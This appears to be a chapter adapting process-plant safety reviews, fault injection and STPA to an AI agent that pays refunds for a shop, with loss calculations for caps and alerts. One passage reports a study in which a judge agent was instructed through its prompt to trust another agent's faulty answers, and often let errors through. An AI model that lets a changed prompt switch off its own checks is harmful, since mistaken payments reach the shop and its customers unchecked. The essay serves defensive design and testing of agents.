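A review before launch can find many of the weaknesses that would make an agent fail, while the designer can still remove them. The person on duty can stop a faulty agent only after it has started to go wrong. Process engineers also try to review chemical plants while they can still change the design.

### How engineers review a plant

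Mansfield and Cassidy point out that a company may have committed up to 80 percent of a plant's cost by the time its engineers draw the conceptual flowsheet. They found that many safety studies still began only at the detailed design stage, when it was too late to change the process.

Britain's Energy Institute recommends holding a workshop earlier, while the company is still choosing between concepts. Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* explains that the team draws the plant as a few blocks, one for each step such as storage or heating, and suggests what could go wrong at each. The team then applies six guidewords to each event: eliminate, substitute, minimise, moderate, segregate and simplify. "Segregate" is the guidance's term for limitation of effects, and means using distance or barriers. In Ellis's sample record, the event is an explosion inside a storage tank that contains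 air and vapour. "Eliminate" leads to a roof that floats on the liquid, leaving no space for vapour. The team also records that the site has no floating-roof tanks but that the technology is established elsewhere in the industry.

Skinner (2018), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a small team at BP that includes process engineers, a safety engineer, and people who operate and maintain the equipment. The operators matter because they know how the work is actually done, which may differ from the plan. Some teams use a checklist as well as guidewords, but Skinner warns that it can narrow people's thinking. Rayner Brown (2020), in *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis*, adds that checklist questions often just rephrase the principles, so a team finds only the solutions it already knows. Her method therefore gives the team examples of fixes from real plants.

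Companies that know the principles don't always use them. *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety* (Edwards, 2004) reports a survey with 63 replies from 11 countries. All the respondents knew about inherent safety, and 70 percent said they had used it. Of the 39 reasons they gave for not using it, 25 were doubts about the benefits or a preference for traditional methods. The respondents worked in industry, regulation and research, and 15 were known enthusiasts, so the survey probably overstates how widely companies use the approach.

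Time is another obstacle. Edwards quotes a designer whose managers told him it was too late to change a hazardous process and to add safety equipment instead. Another company had a fire and a large chlorine leak, then rebuilt the same kind of large storage tank. Equipment to make chlorine on site as needed would have been inherently safer but would have taken longer to install, and the company feared losing customers.

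### A review for an AI agent

The shop should hold its review before issuing any credentials and repeat it whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change. The review team needs the developer who configures the harness, the person who manages the bank and hosting accounts, an employee who has handled refunds by hand, and someone who may be on duty when the agent fails. It also needs someone with the authority to postpone the launch, because otherwise the team may be told that its findings came too late.

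The list of worst actions can replace the engineers' block diagram. The team first asks whether the agent needs each tool, credential and data store, then applies the four principles to those that remain.

| Principle | Question | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of effects | How much could the agent destroy or spend if every check approved its actions? | Attempt the worst actions on a copy of the system, using copies of the agent's credentials | The system refuses, or the loss stays below a limit the owner has accepted in writing |
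| Preventing knock-on effects | What else fails if the agent passes on a false report or gets stuck? | Report a delivered parcel as lost, then fill the agent's queue | Nobody receives a refund or replacement, and the other agents keep working |
| Tolerance | What happens after an ordinary mistake at the worst moment? | Delete a record, return half an order, and stop the agent just after it pays | Staff restore the record, the lookup returns an error, and the customer receives one payment |
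| Clear status | Can the person on duty see what the agent has actually done? | Make the test bank reject a payment that the agent reports as complete, and send an alert at night | The screen shows that the payment failed, and the person stops the agent within ten minutes |

For the first test, a person or a script should use the credentials directly. If the team asks the agent to empty the account and it declines, the team learns little about what would happen if it complied.

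The team should write the pass conditions before testing, so that nobody relaxes them to meet a launch date. A fixed limit needs only a few tests, at and around the limit, but any test that depends on a model's behaviour needs many runs. If an agent passes all 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent.

### Injecting faults to see how far they travel

The lost-parcel test is an example of fault injection, deliberately introducing an error and observing what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for a team to wait for them in a live system. Injection also lets the team repeat a fault after changing the design.

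In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems of cooperating agents by changing the agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs, or repeating and misdirecting their messages. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and can send it back for revision. Camel pairs two agents, which here shopped on a simulated website. Each system ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

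The researchers calculated a robustness score for each fault:

Robustness = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it

The table compares the two systems with the clearest difference. Ranges cover the two models and, for faulty instructions, both kinds of fault.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody can carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
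| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An instruction to trust another agent, whose output contains errors | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

Table-Critic's review step probably explains much of its advantage, but the two systems also did different work. Each task ran only once, so some failures may be due to chance. This matters most for Camel, which completed only 33 to 38 percent of its tasks even without a fault.

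The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's answers without checking them, then put errors in those answers. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. A designer can't rely on this, since a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one. Putting the check in ordinary software is safer because a changed prompt can't switch it off. MetaGPT, for example, handled repeated and misdirected messages well because fixed code filtered them out.

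Jia and colleagues also measured whether a system reacted to a fault, corrected it, and then finished the task. When the researchers corrupted tool calls, the systems reacted in at least 85 percent of cases and corrected every fault they reacted to. Yet in the worst case they finished only about 61 percent of those tasks. The shop should therefore check the final state of the bank and the order records, even if the log shows that the agent corrected the error.

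The shop can create realistic faults by altering a correct message from a normal run or replaying an earlier failure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends both methods and suggests injecting faults where one agent hands work to another, because an error "gains authority" each time an agent relays it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool records the normal and altered runs in the same format, but people still have to compare them.

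Suppose the shop, as a test, changes one courier report from "delivered" to "lost". The team records whether the error reaches the summary, the refund decision, the payment request or the bank. If the refund agent looks up the parcel and finds that it arrived, the error stops at the refund decision. The team should then put the same error in the courier's record, so that the lookup confirms the false report and only the limits on payments can reduce the damage. The team needs a test bank account for this, because an error that reached the real bank would pay a real refund.

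### Looking for unsafe commands

Fault injection finds only the faults that someone thought to inject. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to look for faults. It comes from the same system-safety tradition as the objection to grading separate safeguards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI systems.

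The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands going out and feedback coming back. Finally, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | "Pay this refund" | "Stop the agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A customer who is owed money gets nothing | The agent keeps paying mistaken refunds |
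| Someone gives it when it does harm | The shop pays a refund that nobody is owed | The agent stops halfway through moving records |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shop pays before the returned goods arrive | The agent stops six hours after the fault began |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent pays only half of a batch | Staff restart the agent before fixing the fault |

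Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe command. The controller's model of the system's state may be wrong, the command may never arrive, or the feedback may be late or false.

STPA can find dangers in a system where every part works as its designer intended. An analyst using it at Three Mile Island would have asked how the operators could tell whether the valve had closed, and could have found that the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. A guideword review could miss this, because its questions are mainly about what the plant contains.

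On the other hand, an STPA diagram shows only the connections the analyst knows about, so it could leave out the hosting key in a forgotten file. A guideword review that starts with a search for credentials is more likely to find the key, and the reviewers first ask whether the agent needs such access at all. An STPA analyst might accept the access and focus on controlling it. Barrett and colleagues also say that their version does not yet fully cover systems with several agents or with no single controller.

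The shop should do the guideword review first, because it takes less time and may remove tools that would otherwise need analysis. It can then use STPA for the payments and deletions that remain.

### Recalculating the refund loss

In the earlier worst case, the refund agent paid 20 mistaken €500 refunds a minute for six hours. The table changes one thing at a time. The last column assumes ten copies of the agent with the same fault, each with its own cap.

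| Change | Calculation for one agent | Largest loss, one agent | Largest loss, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × €500 × 360 minutes | €3.6 million | €36 million |
| A cap of €5,000 in any 24 hours | 10 refunds × €500 | €5,000 a day | €50,000 a day |
| Someone notices and stops the fault within ten minutes | 20 × €500 × 10 minutes | €100,000 | €1 million |
| The shop recovers 80 percent of the payments | €3.6 million × 0.2 | €720,000 | €7.2 million |

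The cap is the only measure that works if nobody acts during the fault, although the bank's software has to enforce it. Keeping the loss to €100,000 depends on a working alert and a person who answers it. If that person misses one alert in ten, and each missed alert lets the fault run for the full six hours, the average loss per fault is €450,000 and the worst is still €3.6 million. Keeping the loss to €720,000 depends on staff tracing 7,200 payments and on banks or customers returning most of the money.

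The changes also work together. At full speed, the agent reaches the cap after 30 seconds. Stopping it within ten minutes therefore saves nothing on the first day, but prevents another €5,000 loss on each following day. If the shop also recovers 80 percent of the money, the first day's loss falls to €1,000.

If each copy of the agent has its own cap, adding copies for a busy season raises the total possible loss. A single cap of €5,000 a day on the shared payment account would prevent this, but one faulty copy could then use up the whole allowance and stop the other nine from paying genuine refunds, which is a knock-on effect. The shop can keep the shared cap and also limit each copy to €1,000 a day, so that one faulty copy could use only a fifth of the allowance.

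### When the principles conflict

Skinner describes a similar conflict at a fuel terminal, where a team had to choose between three places for new equipment. One was inside a bund, a wall that would contain a leak, but it needed the most pipe joints, each of which could leak. Another was easy to reach but close to a neighbour's control room. The team scored each place from 0 to 10 on five safety goals and chose the third, which narrowly had the best total. Skinner admits that the numbers have no scientific basis and values the discussion more, partly because it led the team to reduce the number of joints.

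A total can hide one terrible score, as the average did for the shop's lost invoices. A team comparing agent designs should therefore reject any that allows a loss the shop couldn't survive before weighing the others.

Dividing a system to stop failures from spreading also makes it more complicated. In ReliabilityBench, a set of fault-injection tests, agents with a simple design recovered from 80.9 percent of faults, while agents that also reflected on their own mistakes recovered from 67.3 percent, according to a summary by tianpan.co (2026). Extra parts can still be worth having. Kletz supported Higee, a rotating distillation machine with more moving parts than the equipment it replaces, because he judged it safer overall. The shop should divide credentials, data and queues before it divides the work among more agents. It should add an agent only if this lets it take a dangerous credential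 away from another, or if fault injection shows that the new agent stops errors that would otherwise get through.

Detailed status information can overwhelm the people who need it. If the agent handles 400 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the employee will probably start to skim. The shop should still log everything, but the screen can leave out more than routine items and show only those that someone may have to act on before a deadline. The team can test the screen the same way it tests the review of staged changes, by planting a serious error in an ordinary day's work. If the employee misses the error, the screen should show less or the shop needs more people.

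A safeguard against one kind of harm can also cause another. As Edwards recounts, industry adopted CFC refrigerants because they didn't burn and were less toxic than the alternatives. CFCs turned out to damage the environment, so companies began to return to propane and ammonia, despite the fire risk. Undo creates a similar problem for privacy because it requires keeping data that someone wanted to delete. Under European Union law, customers can often require a company to erase their personal data. The company normally has a month to respond, so a 30-day archive leaves almost no margin.

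The shop should therefore separate ordinary deletion from legal erasure. The agent's delete tool can keep moving records to the archive. When a customer asks for erasure, an employee confirms the request and decides which records the shop must keep, such as invoices for tax. Ordinary software then permanently removes the rest from the live system and the archive. The agent should have no access to this software, because nobody can undo the removal. Backups need a fixed expiry date, and the shop needs a list of erased customer numbers so it can repeat the erasures after restoring an old backup.

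Tight limits make an agent less useful, and users may switch them off. To choose a limit that people will keep, the shop can start by comparing the refunds it pays on its busiest ordinary day with the loss it can afford. If the busiest day comes to €4,500 and the shop can afford to lose €5,000, a €5,000 cap will rarely interfere. If the busiest day comes to €20,000, the same cap would block three quarters of that day's refunds by value, and someone would soon raise it. In that case, the shop should let the agent pay only small refunds, up to the cap, and have employees handle the rest.

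In a chapter of *Process Plants* called "Do We Go Too Far in Removing Risk?", Kletz also asks whether it makes sense to control every conceivable risk, however trivial or unlikely. He discusses risks to output and efficiency separately from risks of death or injury. Kletz usually wanted to redesign a plant so that it needed less protective equipment, but here he considers simply adding less of it and accepting more risk.

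The shop can accept the risk of an agent's mistake without adding a safeguard if the worst outcome is small, someone can reverse it, and repetition can't make it large. An awkward sentence in an email to a customer usually meets all three conditions. Deleting the only customer database fails the first two, so the shop can't ignore that risk just because it is unlikely. A mistaken refund of €20 is small, but 20 a minute for six hours would cost €144,000. The shop can safely ignore single errors of that size only while the daily cap limits their total.
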